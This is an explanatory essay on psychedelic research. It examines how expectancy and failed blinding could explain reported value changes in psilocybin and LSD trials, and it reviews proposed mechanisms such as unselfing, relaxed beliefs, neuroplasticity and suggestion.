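
The King's trial shows how much a control group can matter. Both studies measured neuroticism with the same questionnaire. In the survey, it fell by 2.6 points after four weeks, which would look like a benefit of the drug. In the trial, 25 mg of psilocybin lowered it by only about one point relative to placebo at day 85, with an interval from a fall of 3.6 to a rise of 1.6. The survey's gain for family has never been tested against placebo.

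A placebo-controlled trial could include the survey's twelve questions, which would take each volunteer a few minutes, but it would have to be much bigger than the one at King's. With 30 people in each group, a trial could reliably detect a rise in the importance of family only if the rise were about 1.3 points or more. Detecting the 0.57-point rise that Calder and colleagues found at four weeks would require roughly 150 people in each group.

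## Expectancy and failed blinding: how much they could explain

Functional unblinding lets people's expectations affect their answers, even in a trial large enough to detect a small rise in the importance they give to family. Researchers have been measuring parts of this problem since the 1950s, mostly in studies of symptoms and mood.

### Placebos passed off as psychedelics

In a study published in 1955, Abramson, Jarvik and colleagues gave 33 people tap water in place of LSD, which has no taste, smell or colour. The volunteers sat in groups of two to five, and some of the others in each group had taken LSD. Of the 28 who answered the original list of 47 questions about symptoms, 26 reported at least one. About 61% had moist palms, half had a headache, and a quarter felt as if they were in a dream.

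Some of the volunteers given water would probably have had damp hands and a headache anyway after a day of psychological tests. No more than two said shapes or colours looked different. The symptoms most often peaked after half an hour, when people were presumably most nervous, whereas the effects of LSD peaked an hour or two later. The number of symptoms reported also depended on the questions. Five other volunteers answered a revised list, which left out symptoms that were about as common on water as on LSD, and none of them reported more than four symptoms at a time.

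Linton and Langs (1962), in *Placebo Reactions in a Study of Lysergic Acid Diethylamide*, compared 20 actors who drank tap water with 30 who took LSD. On a list of 74 possible effects, the LSD group averaged 39 over the day and the placebo group averaged 11. At their peak, 27 of the 30 people on LSD scored higher than anyone on placebo. So expectation in a laboratory rarely produces effects like those of a full dose.

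Olson, Suissa-Rocheleau and colleagues (2020), in *Tripping on nothing*, tried to make expectation as strong as they could. They told 33 students in Montreal that they would take a small dose of a drug similar to psilocybin, without mentioning a placebo, and gave each of them an inert capsule. The room had coloured lights, a DJ and psychedelic paintings. Up to 11 researchers in white coats carried clipboards, and six or seven accomplices mingled with the students and pretended to feel the drug.

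Most of the students (61%) reported some effect. One saw a painting move. Another felt the effects wear off and then return, and asked afterwards where she could get the drug. On some scales of a questionnaire about altered consciousness, several students scored as high as people usually do on moderate or high doses of psilocybin. But the other 39% noticed nothing unusual, and the average score rose only from about 1 to 4 out of 100. When the researchers asked 17 of the students what they had taken, two were certain it was a psychedelic, six were certain it was a placebo, and the rest were unsure.

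Without a control group, the study can't separate the effects of the capsule, the room and the accomplices. It also ended the same evening, so it couldn't show whether a placebo trip can change someone's account of their values months later. The Hopkins dose trial offers a hint that it can. Olson and colleagues point out that two of its 18 volunteers ranked their placebo session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. But earlier psilocybin sessions may again have affected their answers.

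### The self-blinding trial

Microdoses are easier to disguise than full doses. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (2021), Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues recruited people who already planned to microdose and taught them online how to hide the doses from themselves.

Participants put their own drug, usually about 13 micrograms of LSD, into opaque capsules and left other capsules empty. They packed the capsules into eight weekly envelopes, each with a printed code, then shuffled the envelopes and drew four. This randomly gave each person four weeks of placebo, four weeks with microdoses or two weeks of each. In a microdose week, two of the four capsules contained the drug. When participants scanned the code, the researchers could tell what was in the envelope, but the participants could not. Each day they took a capsule, participants had to guess whether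 it was a microdose or a placebo and could not answer "unsure".

Of the 240 people who started, 191 finished. They guessed correctly 72% of the time. Participants knew that three quarters of the capsules they had made were empty, and someone who guessed "placebo" at random three quarters of the time would be right about 62% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). So the blinding was imperfect but much better than in full-dose trials.

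By the fifth week, the microdose group had improved in well-being, mindfulness and life satisfaction, and their openness had risen significantly, but none of these changes differed significantly from those on placebo. Without a placebo group, the rise in openness would have looked like more evidence that psychedelics make people more open. The table shows some of the differences between the groups before and after the researchers accounted for participants' guesses about what they had taken.

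| Measure | Microdose minus placebo | After accounting for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of drug effects, same day | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Energy, same day | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Creativity, same day | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Mood, same day | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Social connectedness, end of week | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Agreeableness, week 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Openness, week 5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The four same-day differences were significant at first, but after the adjustment only the difference in the strength of the drug's effects remained significant. Among people who had taken the same kind of capsule, those who thought it was a microdose gave significantly better ratings in 21 of 22 comparisons. One participant wrote to the researchers that "an empty pill with strong belief/intentions makes nearly everything" after learning that all their capsules had been placebos.

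Adjusting for guesses can also hide a real effect. Suppose microdoses do improve mood, and people who feel unusually cheerful conclude that they have taken one. Those who took a microdose but guessed placebo will mostly be people whose mood it barely improved, and comparing them with people who correctly guessed placebo will make the drug look ineffective. This could have happened because the researchers asked for the guess after the mood questions. However, most participants said they had based their guesses on physical sensations and changes in perception, and 86% said that before being asked, they had already been wondering what they had taken.

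The results at week 5 don't have this weakness, because the groups hardly differed even before the adjustment. They can't rule out very small effects, and Szigeti and colleagues calculate that confirming a difference in well-being as small as the one they saw would take about 1,500 people. The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of a full dose. But it does show how much enthusiasts can seem to change on empty capsules, since three quarters of the participants described themselves as active advocates of psychedelic use.

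### How often people guess correctly at full doses

Researchers checked whether blinding had worked in only 33 of 112 randomised trials, according to a review by Diana Orsini, Josh Rosenblat and colleagues described in *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers* (Giroday, 2026). In trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, blinding failed for more than 90% of participants.

*Control Conditions in Randomized Trials of Psychedelics* (Nayak, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) lists the blinding results trial by trial. In one large psilocybin trial from 2022, 94% of participants and 92% of therapists correctly guessed which treatment the participant had received after the first session, and on average both groups were about 90% certain. The control students in the 1960s LSD trial and at the Good Friday service also soon realized they were in the control group. The table shows how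 well some other blinding methods worked.

| Disguise | Participants | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 micrograms of LSD, compared with 200 | Right in all 24 sessions | Two therapists, each wrong once |
| Ephedrine, a stimulant, compared with 800 micrograms of LSD | Nearly all thought they had taken LSD | Right in 19 of 20 cases |
| A drink that looked and tasted like ayahuasca and caused nausea | 5 of 15 thought it was ayahuasca; nobody on ayahuasca thought it was placebo | No figure |
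| Dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that alters perception at high doses, compared with psilocybin | 2 of 20 took it for a classic psychedelic | No figure |

Ephedrine worked best, but mainly because of what the researchers told the patients. The patients didn't know that the trial involved two drugs, and were told that some people react strongly to LSD and others only slightly, so those on ephedrine concluded that they were having a slight reaction. Both groups therefore believed they had taken LSD, but they still differed in how powerful they thought the experience had been, and someone who thinks that LSD barely affected them has little reason to expect new values.

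A psilocybin trial in cancer patients, *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* (2016), also relied on instructions. It used a very low dose of psilocybin as the comparison, and five of the eight monitors who were asked misunderstood the design. Monitors still rated the strength of the high dose at 7.0 out of 10 on average and the low dose at 1.7, but they rated more than 12% of the low-dose sessions at 4 or above. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* (2026) describes telling volunteers that they might receive any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a sedative, when the only options were psilocybin and placebo.

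Researchers could also compare two doses that people can't tell apart. Nayak and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers recognised both 100 and 200 micrograms of LSD as high doses but couldn't distinguish them. If the higher dose changed values more, expectation would be an unlikely explanation. But the difference between the effects of two strong doses is probably small, so detecting it would take a very large trial.

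### A worked example

Suppose that psilocybin has no effect on people's values, but that trial participants who believe they took it rate their concern for others 0.5 standard deviations higher than those who believe they took a placebo. How large a difference would the trial find between its psilocybin and placebo groups?

How much expectancy and failed blinding could explain depends on how many people in each group believe they had the drug. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* (2026) reports figures from a trial in England's National Health Service. All 13 patients asked in the psilocybin group guessed their group correctly, as did seven of the 10 asked in the placebo group, so the other three thought they had taken psilocybin.

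- In the psilocybin group, everyone believes they had the drug, so the average rises by 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50.
- In the placebo group, 30% believe it, so the average rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- The trial finds a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, although the drug did nothing.

The false difference equals the effect of belief × (the sum of the two groups' correct-guess rates − 1), which here is 0.5 × (1.00 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.35. It would be zero if both groups guessed at random, and 0.5 if everyone guessed correctly.

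The calculation assumes that belief has the same effect in both groups, that people are either convinced or not, and that they use the drug's immediate effects, not any change in their values, to guess which treatment they got. Whether believing they got the drug raises ratings or believing they got the placebo lowers them doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the difference between the two.

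The assumed gap of 0.5 is a guess, but some evidence suggests it could be that large. *Control Group Outcomes in Trials of Psilocybin, SSRIs, or Esketamine for Depression* (2025) found that control patients in psilocybin trials improved by only 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 for patients on placebo pills in antidepressant trials. Patients given psilocybin improved about as much as those given other active treatments. Disappointment is an obvious explanation, since control patients in psilocybin trials take the capsule "and then nothing happens", as Szigeti told ConsultantLive, a medical news site. But the trials also differed in other ways, so disappointment may account for only part of the gap.

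The same method works for the King's trial, where reported change was 0.37 points higher on 25 mg than on placebo. If the volunteers guessed as well as the NHS patients, believing they had taken psilocybin would have to add 0.37 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.53 points, to explain the whole difference. Volunteers who believed this would then average 0.47, and the rest −0.06, or practically no change. Neither figure is absurd, so expectation could in principle explain all of the reported change, but its effect would have to be strong, since 0.53 points means marking roughly every second item one step higher.

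### Do expectations predict who improves?

If expectation drives the response to psilocybin, people who expect more should usually change more. Researchers tested this in the trial that compared psilocybin with the antidepressant escitalopram. The day before the first dose, patients rated from 0 to 100 how much they thought each treatment would improve their mental health (*A critical evaluation of QIDS-SR-16 using data from a trial of psilocybin*). *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* (2026) reports that they expected about twice as much improvement from psilocybin (54) as from escitalopram (28).

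In the escitalopram group, patients who had expected more from that drug improved more. An expectation rating 22 points higher was associated with an extra 3.9-point drop on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. In the psilocybin group, expectations of psilocybin didn't significantly predict improvement on any measure. When the researchers adjusted for expectations, psilocybin's apparent advantage disappeared. According to the review, low expectations had limited improvement in the escitalopram group, while high expectations had not increased it in the psilocybin group.

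That is weak evidence against the simplest version of the expectancy explanation. Only 55 patients had answered the questions about expectations, so each group had fewer than 30, and a correlation below about 0.4 would usually not be significant. People who expected nothing from psilocybin probably didn't volunteer, which makes any link harder to detect. The rating also measured what patients hoped for the day before dosing, whereas the worked example is about what they believe once the drug has taken effect.

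Another result from the same trial fits expectancy better. More suggestible patients improved more on psilocybin, by 3.5 Hamilton points per standard deviation of suggestibility, but not on escitalopram. Perhaps improvement depends on how readily people take up the ideas around them during and after the session, rather than on how much they hoped for beforehand. If so, changes in values would depend partly on what the therapists and other participants care about.

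### Comparisons with open-label antidepressants

If nearly everyone in a psychedelic trial knows what they have taken, researchers can compare them with patients who know they are taking an ordinary antidepressant. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (Williams, Barnett and Szigeti, 2026) made this comparison using eight psychedelic trials (249 patients) and 16 open-label antidepressant trials (7,921 patients). The difference was 0.3 points on the Hamilton depression scale in favour of antidepressants, with an interval from 1.4 points in favour of psychedelics to 2.0 in favour of antidepressants. Patients in both groups improved by about 12 points on average, according to UCSF's *Are Psychedelics Better Antidepressants* (2026). Szigeti had hoped to show that psychedelics would still do much better.

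The comparison also gives an estimate of how much more patients improve when they know they are getting the drug. Patients improved 1.3 points more in open-label antidepressant trials than in blinded ones, only about a tenth of the total improvement. This difference leaves out part of the placebo effect, because patients in blinded trials also hope they are getting the drug. In psychedelic trials, blinding made no significant difference, which Williams and colleagues say confirms that these trials are always effectively open-label. But there were so few patients that the uncertainty interval included an effect of blinding as large as the one for antidepressants.

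Patients were not randomly assigned to one set of trials or the other. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* notes that the trials differed in their patients, intensity of treatment and timing of tests, and calls the result a sensitivity analysis. If the psychedelic trials enrolled patients who were harder to treat, an equal improvement would understate how well psychedelics work. The result also doesn't mean that psychedelics don't work, as Szigeti stressed, because antidepressants beat placebo in blinded trials.

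### Guesses that follow from a real effect

People sometimes correctly guess which treatment they received because the treatment worked. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers asked patients to explain their guesses. Of the 26 placebo patients who guessed correctly, 20 mentioned a lack of improvement. Of the 18 patients who correctly guessed that they were on the drug, 11 mentioned improvement. Even a perfectly blinded trial of an effective drug would therefore end with many correct guesses, so it would be a mistake to treat all of them as a source of bias.

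This defence is weaker for full doses of psychedelics. Someone who sees the walls move an hour after taking a capsule knows what was in it, long before they could notice whether they care more about their family. The defence is stronger when researchers wait weeks before asking participants to guess what they took.

The effects of expectation and the drug may not be separable. *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* (2026) notes that psychotherapists regard patients' expectations as one of the ways therapy works, and that some researchers describe psychedelics as "active super-placebos". If psilocybin makes people more responsive to their own hopes, the drug and the hopes could together produce a change that neither would produce alone.

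The felt experience also makes it hard to hide the drug from participants. Suppose a man feels for an hour that strangers matter as much as his own children, and afterwards gives more to charity. He would almost certainly notice that he had taken something. A trial that hid the drug perfectly would probably have to remove the experience, which may be what causes the change. If it is, blinding would fail because the treatment was working as intended.

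This is a fair argument about causes, but researchers still need to check whether the man has changed. His values may have changed if his hopes and the drug together made him more generous, whatever each contributed, but not if he only describes himself as more generous because he thinks psilocybin has that effect. Most of the trials in this section can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they too rely on self-reports.

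### From mood to values

Nearly all this evidence concerns depression, mood and drug sensations. The guess rates also apply to studies of values, since people recognise a full dose of LSD whatever the researchers plan to ask them about. The expectancy effect may differ in size. A depressed patient who has waited months for psilocybin has much more reason to be disappointed by a placebo than a healthy volunteer does. But someone who knows psychedelics by reputation may already firmly expect to become less materialistic and closer to nature.

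The closest evidence on values comes from the personality scores in the microdose trial. How often participants guessed they had taken a microdose, rightly or wrongly, was significantly related to their openness and agreeableness scores at the end. Believing that one is taking a psychedelic may therefore slightly shift even a before-and-after score. But people who were becoming more open for other reasons might also have been more likely to think the capsules were working.

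Reported change is probably more vulnerable to expectancy, because the Life Changes Inventory mentions the psilocybin experience, which prompts people to draw on their ideas about the drug. The King's results fit this, since the groups differed clearly only in reported change, even though the volunteers' expectations and the broken blinding were the same for every measure. If expectation inflated all self-ratings equally, empathy and agreeableness should have risen on psilocybin too.

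Failed blinding also makes some null results more convincing. It usually biases a trial toward the changes people expect, and psychedelics' reputation leads people to expect a fall in authoritarian views. Yet those views fell no more with psilocybin than with escitalopram. Expectation should have helped to produce a difference, so finding none is stronger evidence than it would be in a well-blinded trial of the same size.

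Olson and colleagues recommend separating the effects of belief from those of the drug by varying both. Half the participants would expect a psychedelic and half a placebo, and half of each group would receive the drug. This might work with microdoses, but nobody could take a full dose and still believe it was a placebo. *On the meaning of “plasticity” in neuroscience and mental health research* (2026) proposes a design better suited to full doses, which would randomly assign volunteers to psilocybin or placebo and to either a supportive setting with music and comfortable furniture or a plain medical room. To study values, researchers could also ask volunteers, before the first dose, which of their priorities they expect to change. If those who expected to care more about nature changed mainly in that way, and those who expected to become more spiritual mainly became more spiritual, expectation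 would be the likelier cause.

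## How a psychedelic experience might change values

Expectation may explain some of the changes in values that people report after taking psychedelics. If the rest are real, a few hours on a drug can change what a person cares about months later. Researchers have attributed this to the feeling of unity during the session, a loosening of old beliefs, new growth in the brain, and the influence of other people while the drug makes someone unusually impressionable.

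In an invented case, Helen, an accountant who has always put her career first, takes psilocybin. Six months later she turns down a promotion to spend more time with her ill brother. Any of these explanations could account for her decision, and more than one may be true. But they imply different things about what would have happened if she had forgotten the session, slept through it or had it in different company.

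### Loosened self-boundaries

In *Psychedelic unselfing*, Kähönen argues that worries about the self distort people's values by crowding out other things they would care about if they noticed them. For example, someone might spend an ordinary day noticing whatever affects her own prospects, such as a colleague's bonus or a curt email from her manager. The idea comes from the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who used the word "unselfing" for a shift of attention away from oneself. She described brooding at a window over an injury to her prestige and then seeing a hovering kestrel. For a moment she was aware only of the kestrel, and afterwards the injury seemed less important.

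Psychedelics may do the same thing more forcefully, by weakening the sense of a self separate from the world. Kähönen describes three steps. First Helen becomes less preoccupied with herself, then she notices how much other things matter, such as her brother's loneliness, and finally those things become part of what motivates her. Each step makes the next one possible but doesn't guarantee it. Whether she completes all three steps may depend on whether she wanted to change, whether she thinks about the session afterwards, and whether the people around her have a way of making sense of it.

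Helen may also have loved her brother all along and lost sight of it while building a career. Kähönen distinguishes this kind of reconnection with a value, which the 13 cancer patients described, from gaining a new one. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by combining a values questionnaire with a diary. If Helen rates family at 9 out of 10 both before and after the experience, but starts seeing her brother every week instead of once a month, she has probably reconnected. If her rating rises from 5 to 9, family looks more like a new priority, although someone who has badly lost touch with a value might also rate it low.

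Seven of the 15 studies in Kähönen's review found a statistical link between changed values and experiences such as ego-dissolution or awe. Like the link with oceanic boundlessness in the King's trial, these are only correlations. But researchers can randomly assign people to feel a little awe without drugs, and Kähönen cites work in which awe made people more generous. That supports the idea that unselfing leads to concern for others, but generosity right after a moment of awe doesn't show a lasting change in values.

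The theory predicts that people in many different settings should become less interested in status and success and more concerned for others. The King's volunteers reported only small changes in how much they valued worldly achievement. Some historical cases also fit the theory poorly. The Manson Family used psychedelics, and so did Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

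Kähönen replies that people can lose interest in themselves and then devote themselves to a xenophobic group or a murderous ideology. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any devotion would then fit it. A stricter version would predict a rise in universalism as well as in loyalty to one's own group, and a cult member would not show both.

### Relaxed beliefs

When people look into the hollow side of a mask, they usually see an ordinary face that sticks out. They have seen so many faces that their expectation outweighs the visual evidence. Many neuroscientists think perception generally works this way. The brain keeps making predictions from what it already believes, and it changes a belief only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Statisticians call the existing belief a prior.

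Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston applied this idea to psychedelics in *REBUS and the anarchic brain* (2019), where REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". In their model, the brain arranges its priors in layers, from simple expectations about edges and sounds up to broad assumptions about the world and the self. Psychedelics stimulate serotonin 2A receptors, which are especially common in the regions that handle the broad assumptions. This makes the brain less confident in those assumptions, so sensations, memories and feelings that they would normally suppress can change them.

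Suppose Helen's rough estimate of how much a career matters to a good life is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. She is confident in it, so it has a weight of 4. Then, one emotional afternoon, she feels strongly that the right figure is 2. That feeling has a weight of 1. Her new estimate is the weighted average of the two.

- Without a drug, it is (4 × 8 + 1 × 2) ÷ 5 = 6.8.
- On psilocybin, which in this example cuts the weight of her old belief from 4 to 1, it is (1 × 8 + 1 × 2) ÷ 2 = 5.

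The same feeling lowers her estimate by 3 points on the drug and 1.2 points without it. Whether the change lasts depends on what she experiences afterward. Once the drug has worn off, her confidence returns, and her new estimate of 5 has a weight of 4. Suppose she goes back to an office where everyone acts as if the right answer were 8, and each week there has a weight of 1. Over three weeks her estimate rises to 5.6, then 6.1, then 6.5, which reverses about half the change. If she spends those weeks with her brother instead, and they feel like more evidence for 2, her estimate keeps falling.

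Most of the gains in the survey by Calder and colleagues had also faded after four weeks. But the model would have fit lasting gains just as well with a different assumption about the weeks after the session, so this result is a weak test of the model.

A better test would look at people who already neglect themselves. A woman who has ruined her health by caring for her parents, for example, may decide that her own life deserves more attention if psychedelics loosen her firmest beliefs. If they instead work by turning attention away from the self, she should become more concerned for others, or at least no less. Researchers could give people like her either psilocybin or a placebo, to control for regression to the mean. The King's volunteers reported a large increase in self-acceptance, which perhaps fits the relaxed-beliefs explanation slightly better, but the trial was not designed to test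 this.

### Brain entropy and later well-being

Brain scans give the model some support. *An international brain imaging analysis reveals how psychedelics rewire neural circuits* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that pooled data from several laboratories. Psilocybin and LSD reliably increased the functional connections between regions that handle sensory input and regions involved in abstract thought. The model predicts roughly this pattern, since it holds that raw sensation gains more influence on broad assumptions, but the finding covers only the hours of the trip, not the months after it.

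Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*. They gave 1 mg of psilocybin as a placebo to 28 healthy adults who had never taken a psychedelic, then gave them 25 mg a month later. They used electrodes on the scalp to measure how irregular the participants' brain activity was, which researchers call brain entropy. The measure works like file compression, where a more irregular signal shrinks less.

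Entropy rose one and two hours after the high dose. People with more irregular activity at two hours reported more psychological insight the next day (a correlation of 0.59), and higher entropy across the session predicted a larger gain in well-being a month later (0.66). In a mediation analysis, insight accounted for part of the link between entropy and well-being. UCSF, where some of the researchers work, takes this as a sign that the trip itself is important for the lasting benefits (UCSF, 2026).

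That may be right, but people who respond more strongly to the drug would have higher entropy, a more intense trip and more of its other effects, including any growth of new connections. The correlations can't show which of these improved their well-being. The low dose also always came first, and most people found it no more unusual than an everyday state of mind, so they knew which session was the high dose. Lyons and colleagues also report no measure of values, so entropy might predict feeling better without predicting any change in what people care about.

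### Insights that are wrong

Helen's arithmetic works the same way whether or not the new feeling is accurate. If she had felt just as strongly that her brother was stealing from her, she would have lost her weakened trust in him just as easily. McGovern and colleagues develop this objection in *An integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (2024), arguing that the drugs can loosen old beliefs and strengthen the feeling of insight at the same time, so that a person becomes unusually convinced of a false idea.

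The feeling of insight can mislead people even when they haven't taken a drug. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims in which one word was scrambled. When people solved the anagram with a sudden "aha", they tended to rate the claim as more likely to be true, although solving an anagram is no evidence for the claim.

Some patients also seem to recover memories of trauma on psilocybin. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* comments on such cases among people treated for anorexia and warns that false memories, beliefs and accusations could result. It advises therapists not to confirm or dismiss a memory without outside evidence.

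Some people who say that a psychedelic reconnected them with their old values could have first formed those values during the session. According to *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory*, people seem to recall events from a trip less well than ordinary events, but those events may feel more familiar. A new conviction might therefore feel like something the person had always known.

It is harder to say what would make a new value false. One reasonable check is whether Helen still endorses her choice a year later, when she knows what she has given up for it and understands how the drug may have influenced her.

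### Growth in the brain

Learning alters the connections between neurons, so a drug that makes connections grow might make people easier to change. On this account, the growth that psilocybin triggers makes learning easier for some days or weeks, and whatever Helen does in that time changes her more than it usually would. If she visits her brother every evening, the visits become a habit and then a priority. The weeks after the session would then matter more than the session itself, and she could change even if she never felt a sense of unity.

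The growth is fairly well established in animals. Shao and colleagues (2021) gave mice a single dose of psilocybin and tracked dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where neurons receive signals, in their frontal cortex. Within a day the spines were about 10% larger and more numerous, and some of the increase remained a month later. *A Single Dose of Psilocybin Increases Synaptic Density* (Raval, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a week after pigs had psilocybin, they had 9% more of a synapse-marking protein in the hippocampus and 6% more in the prefrontal cortex than untreated pigs. *Psychedelic Drugs*, a commentary in the journal eLife, describes a 2026 study that examined the same process in human neurons grown in a dish.

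The animal study closest to values is *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers kept mice with companions for a day on one kind of bedding and alone for a day on another, then let them choose between the two. Young mice come to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adult mice normally don't. After one dose of psilocybin, adults could learn the preference again for at least two weeks. The effect lasted about three weeks with LSD and two days with ketamine, while cocaine had no such effect. In general, the longer a drug's trip lasts in people, the longer its effect lasted in the mice.

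Psilocybin may also let human adults learn about other people as children do. But the mice learned that company is pleasant, which is closer to feeling connected than to caring about others' welfare. A mouse that prefers company might still not give up any food for its companions.

The evidence from living human brains is weaker. In *Psilocybin's effect on human brain synaptic plasticity*, Johansen, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026) gave psilocybin to 15 healthy people and used a radioactive tracer to measure the same synaptic protein as in the pigs. They had designed the study to detect a rise of 5%. When 12 people had complete scans, the average rise a week after the drug was 2% to 3%, which chance could easily produce. The researchers stopped early because a clear result had become unlikely. Second scans tend to show slightly lower values even without a drug, and the study had no placebo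 group, so it may have missed a small increase.

The first five participants took psilocybin inside an MRI scanner, and the other ten took it in a calm room with music. In the room group, the protein rose by 5% to 6%, and the difference from the scanner group was significant in the frontal cortex (p = 0.03). The room group also had stronger mystical-type experiences and reported more lasting benefits three months later. If setting affects the growth of synapses, the experience and the biology would be hard to separate even in principle. But only three people from the scanner group had complete scans, and participants weren't randomly assigned to a setting. Johansen and colleagues rightly call the result preliminary.

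Lyons and colleagues also found a physical change in the brain. A month after a 25 mg dose, water spread less readily along the nerve fibres that link the front of the brain to deeper regions. Learning and meditation can have that effect, but so can ageing and injury. Another method of analysing the scans did not detect it. The change was not related to brain entropy during the session. Scientific American's *Does a psychedelic trip change your brain?* adds that nobody knows how long it lasts or whether it is good for people.

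### Suggestion, company and practice

Helen's guide may have thought that family matters more than work, and psychedelics may make people more receptive to such views. In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers* (2015), Carhart-Harris and colleagues tested ten people on LSD and on placebo. A researcher asked them to imagine things such as tasting an orange or having heavy dictionaries piled on their outstretched hand. They rated what they imagined as feeling more real on LSD than on placebo.

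Imagining a heavy dictionary is very different from adopting someone's view of family life. For suggestion to explain Helen's decision, she would have to pick up the value from the people or ideas around her, feel it strongly because of the drug, and then find company that reinforced it. With a guide who admired ambition, she might have taken the promotion. Kähönen accepts that this happens. Warlike societies in the Amazon and Central America used psychedelics without giving up their values, and the drugs may even have strengthened those values. But Kähönen also cites people who changed in ways that went against their culture, which suggestion alone can't easily explain.

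Setting affects the brain during a trip. *Psychedelic Therapy and the Role of Music* reports that LSD increased brain entropy more when people closed their eyes and listened to music. For *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026) gave 19 mg of psilocybin to 62 people who had never taken a psychedelic, and scanned them while they rested, meditated, listened to music and watched a silent film of clouds.

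A computer program then used each moment of brain activity to predict which of the four things a person was doing. In six people whom the researchers analysed closely, it was right about 62% of the time without psilocybin and 98% of the time with it. So activity that looks disordered on average was organised around what people were doing. The program was also more accurate for people who had stronger mystical-type experiences (a correlation of 0.64) and for those who reported more change in their mindset the next day (0.40).

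The mindset questions covered connection to nature and other people, patience, and inner peace. That makes them more relevant to values than a depression score, but people answered them in the afterglow, a day after an experience that half of them ranked among the most meaningful of their lives. Participants also always did the four scanner activities in the same order. A strong trip changes as it goes on, which alone could make the four activities easier to tell apart in the scans. Stoliker and colleagues think this is unlikely because the pattern was already clear while people rested at the start.

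A month later, nature-relatedness had risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation, almost twice the two-week rise in Kettner's survey. The study had no placebo group. Monash University's *World’s largest study on psychedelic psilocybin finds organisation hidden in the chaos* says further research must show how the reorganised activity relates to lasting changes in the brain.

Half the participants had taken an eight-week mindfulness course before taking the drug. The course made no detectable difference to their experience or to the brain measures. This is slight evidence against the idea that preparation deepens the experience, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the course, and mindfulness practice might matter more afterwards, when people try to keep their new priorities in ordinary life.

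UCSF's *Investigating the Interaction of Psilocybin and Context of Its Administration* describes a more direct test, a randomised trial in healthy volunteers that varies the drug and the setting separately. If the volunteers also ranked their values before and several months after, the trial could show whether the setting affects which values change.

### Forgetting the trip, or not having it

If new connections alone changed people's values, it shouldn't matter whether Helen remembered her session. Nicholas and colleagues (2024) gave eight healthy people psilocybin together with midazolam, a sedative that stops people from forming new memories. The participants still had most of the psychedelic experience but remembered it less well afterwards. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* presents this as tentative evidence that blocking the memory may reduce the long-term benefits.

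This fits the idea that people change because they think about what happened to them. But midazolam also calms people and dampens activity throughout the brain, and it might interfere with the growth of connections between neurons as well as with memory. The pilot provides very little evidence about values, because it had no control group that took psilocybin alone and its long-term questions were about things like insight and well-being.

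A more drastic approach is to give the drug to someone unconscious. Lii and colleagues (2023) did this with ketamine, an anaesthetic that causes a trip at lower doses and relieves depression, though it isn't a classic psychedelic. They randomly assigned 40 depressed patients to receive ketamine or salt water during general anaesthesia for routine surgery. Both groups felt much better over the next few days, and ketamine made no difference. Only 37% of the patients correctly guessed which they had received.

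One possible explanation is that ketamine works through the experience, which anaesthesia prevented. But the patients given saline improved too, so hope, attention or the anaesthetic itself may have helped everyone and hidden an effect of ketamine. We can't tell which explanation is right because the trial had no group that took ketamine while awake.

There is also some evidence that psychedelics can have benefits without a trip. Rosenblat and colleagues (2023) described a patient who took psilocybin while on trazodone, an antidepressant that blocks serotonin 2A receptors. The patient's depression improved without a trip, though one case can't rule out a placebo response. Chemists have also made relatives of psychedelic drugs that seem not to cause trips. One of them, tabernanthalog, made dendritic spines grow in rodents and reduced how much alcohol and heroin they sought, without the head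 twitches that hallucinogens cause in mice. These compounds make it plausible that dendritic growth and some medical benefits don't require a trip, but they provide no evidence that a person's priorities would change without one.

### Whether the experience is necessary

David Yaden and Roland Griffiths, both at Johns Hopkins, argued that the subjective effects of psychedelics are necessary for their lasting benefits. In an article published alongside theirs, David Olson (a chemist at the University of California, Davis, not the Olson who ran the placebo study in Montreal) replied that the subjective effects may not be necessary.

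Yaden and Griffiths relied mainly on the link between mystical-type experience and later improvement, which often holds even after researchers adjust for how strong the drug felt. A later analysis of 233 patients with depression, cited by Johansen and colleagues, also found that those who scored higher for blissful unity improved more, and the association was similar at doses of 1, 10 and 25 mg. Yaden and Griffiths said they would be proved wrong if people gained the full lasting benefits from a psychedelic taken while completely unconscious, because the experience could not then be necessary.

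Olson answered that the experience could be a side effect. If the same receptors cause both the trip and the growth of connections, people with the strongest trips will improve the most even if the trip itself does nothing. He also had practical reasons to hope so. Many patients, such as those with a family history of psychosis, can't safely take a hallucinogen, and supervising each patient for a whole day is expensive. Olson has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that develops drugs meant to work without the trip, and Griffiths had spent much of his career studying mystical experience.

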